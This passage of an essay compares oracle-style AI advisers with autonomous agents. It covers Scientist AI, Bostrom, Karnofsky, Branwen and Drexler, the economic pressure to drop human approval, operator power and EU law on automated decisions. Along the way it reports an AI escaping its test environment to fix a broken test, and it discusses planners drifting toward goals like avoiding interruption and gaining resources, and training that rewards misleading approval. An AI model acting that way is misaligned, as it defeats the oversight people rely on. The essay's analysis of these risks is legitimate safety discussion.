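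The Scientist AI reply applies better to a planning oracle's estimates than to its plans. An honest estimate of the levee's risk doesn't depend on anyone's goals, but the oracle selects the levee because of what building it would achieve. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that asking even a non-agentic system for action plans could bring back the dangers of instrumental goals, such as gaining resources or avoiding interruption. It proposes that the predictor check each plan for harm, so the protection depends on that check.

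To show that an oracle is safer than an agent, its defenders would need evidence that training hasn't selected its estimates for their effects, and that someone or something reliably catches plans like the one with the penalty clause. If users are responsible for catching them, they must reject harmful plans much more often than good ones. Critics would have to show that estimates shift with the reader even after training designed to prevent it, or that strong planners often return dangerous plans that careful reviewers accept. Pointing out that advice changes the world isn't enough. Neither side has done this for a very capable system.

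Intention is hard to establish, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that there is statistical evidence of it when a system reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. If many towns with very different needs all ended up with contracts that the oracle's operator could not lose, that would be evidence of an aim, but it would not show whether the aim came from the model or from the company running it.

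### Good plans for harmful users

An approval step protects the person who approves the plan. If a property developer asks how to sell houses behind a levee before buyers learn how likely the levee is to fail, the developer will gladly approve an effective plan. More accurate estimates make the oracle more dangerous when its user has such aims. The safety argument for Scientist AI doesn't cover this kind of misuse, or agents built on top of the predictor.

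The operator can make the system refuse such requests, but much of the information also has legitimate uses. Engineers can use a list of a levee's weakest points to reinforce it, and a saboteur can use the same list to decide where to dig. Bostrom suggested an oracle that declines to answer when it predicts that answering would be catastrophic. The developer's scheme is far from catastrophic, so the operator would need a lower threshold, which would also block more of the engineers' questions.

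The oracle's operator is another risk. Bostrom warned that an oracle would be "a source of immense power", possibly enough to give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thought the rules about which questions people ask, in what order, and who sees the answers could matter a great deal. For example, a company whose oracle advises 100 towns on floods would learn which land each town plans to protect, and could ask the oracle where to buy land before any council had voted. A council could check its own report thoroughly and still not discover this.

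People arguing about tools and agents tend to overlook one advantage of an oracle. Someone with a harmful plan still needs people to carry it out, and those people can refuse or talk. If a scheme needs 50 people and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If agents do all but five of the jobs, the chance drops to 23%. These figures are invented, and real conspirators choose their helpers, but needing fewer people should still make exposure less likely. When people must carry out the plan, everyone whose work it requires has a kind of approval over it, as does the user who asked for it.

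Karnofsky considered a related objection, that somebody would build an agent to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do this would ignore theories of safe AI, so the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that hostile actors might convert a non-agentic system into an agent and that treaties can't remove the risk entirely. It suggests that people may eventually need a safe agent for defence, and that a trustworthy predictor could help them find out whether one is possible.

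### Why advisers turn into agents

Even a user with no harmful purpose may get tired of approving things. Branwen's economic argument begins with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when one of its steps gets faster. If a person's review takes a fraction *s* of the total time, removing it makes the process

1 / (1 − *s*)

times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person would run twice as fast alone. For a levee that takes three years, including six months of council meetings, the gain is a factor of only 1.2.

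The pressure to skip human approval grows as the AI improves. Suppose a system takes 50 minutes to plan a task and a person takes 10 minutes to approve the plan. Skipping approval makes the process 1.2 times as fast. If a better system plans the task in 5 minutes and approval still takes 10, skipping approval makes the process three times as fast.

Branwen's best example of human approval losing its value is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the people mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. Branwen says that from around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess has an agreed measure of success, whereas a council that overrules its oracle may be making a mistake or may care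 about something the oracle's estimates left out.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns faster. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games and became superhuman only by playing against itself. This is a good reason to let systems act during training but a weaker reason to let them act afterwards, since a system could learn by playing out millions of floods in simulation and then only give advice. Such an oracle would need closer testing, because training on results can select for steering.

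Drexler expected that the economic pressure would not extend to the most important decisions. Missile defence and stock trading need answers faster than people can give them, but high-level strategy usually doesn't. A system good enough to make excellent decisions could instead offer people excellent options. American nuclear strategy took decades of planning, although it provides for an almost immediate response. A town could similarly vote on its flood strategy over several months and let a computer close the gates at night. Drexler predicted that senior officials would keep their authority as long as nobody could force them out.

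That prediction could come true formally but not in practice. Branwen reports signs that a shortage of drone operators in the US Air Force was turning the remaining ones into rubber stamps. An official who keeps the right to decide but has no time to use it is in much the same position.

### The record up to 2026

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on websites for users. Agents that act on people's own accounts, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, reached the mass market in 2026. Connecting an account is also a form of approval, but the user gives it before seeing any plan.

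Branwen had predicted this demand, arguing that people want to be at their destination without having driven, rather than get good advice from Google Maps about the route. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, likewise says that companies build agents because their users want them. It adds that training for effectiveness tends to make models more driven whether or not anyone intends it, and cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

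Karnofsky was right in 2012 that general ability didn't have to arrive as an agent with a built-in goal. The first widely used general models answered questions, and nobody had built them around a utility function. He was also right that programmers could separate working out an action from carrying it out, but that separation also made the models easy to convert into agents. Developers do this much as Tallinn described, with a "master" program that prompts the model for the next step, performs it and repeats. Karnofsky had doubted that such a program could match a person with money to spend, but agents can now spend their users' money. His expectation that a tool would have no reason to mislead anyone has proved least accurate, because he didn't foresee training that rewards approval.

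Yudkowsky's remark that most software acts without asking looks more convincing in 2026 than it did when chatbots were new. A computer doesn't ask permission to reallocate its memory, and he thought people would usually find that human advice added too little to be worth getting. He also insisted that an oracle better than human planners would have to do original computer science, which current models do. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers used throughout computing. But Yudkowsky and his colleagues had given little attention to a period in which hundreds of millions of people would consult general AI systems that mostly just answered questions.

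One commenter on Karnofsky's objection wrote, "Tools won't remain mere tools for long," citing the speed of automatic cars and trading programs. The commenter was right that tools would develop into agents. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns about the interval before they do, because agents that arrive late will be able to use excellent planning tools. It suggests speeding up research on agents and slowing down planners to keep the gap small. In practice, companies have built advisers and agents from the same models, which kept the gap small without that policy. Following the suggestion would also have reduced the time people had to study capable planners that were not yet acting.

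### Where people still decide

Practical guidance remains one of the main uses of ChatGPT. An agent with access to someone's email and bank account couldn't do many of the things people ask about. It could book a removal van, but it couldn't leave a marriage or start a new career on someone's behalf, or pour the concrete for a levee.

Drexler notes that law and institutional rules usually require human oversight of clinical treatment and of experiments on living subjects. Since 2018, the European Union's data protection regulation has also given people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

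SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that this rule didn't apply to it because it only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when choosing whether to lend. The court reached this result without a theory of agency, by looking at how much the person at the end of the process really decided, which a signature alone can't show.
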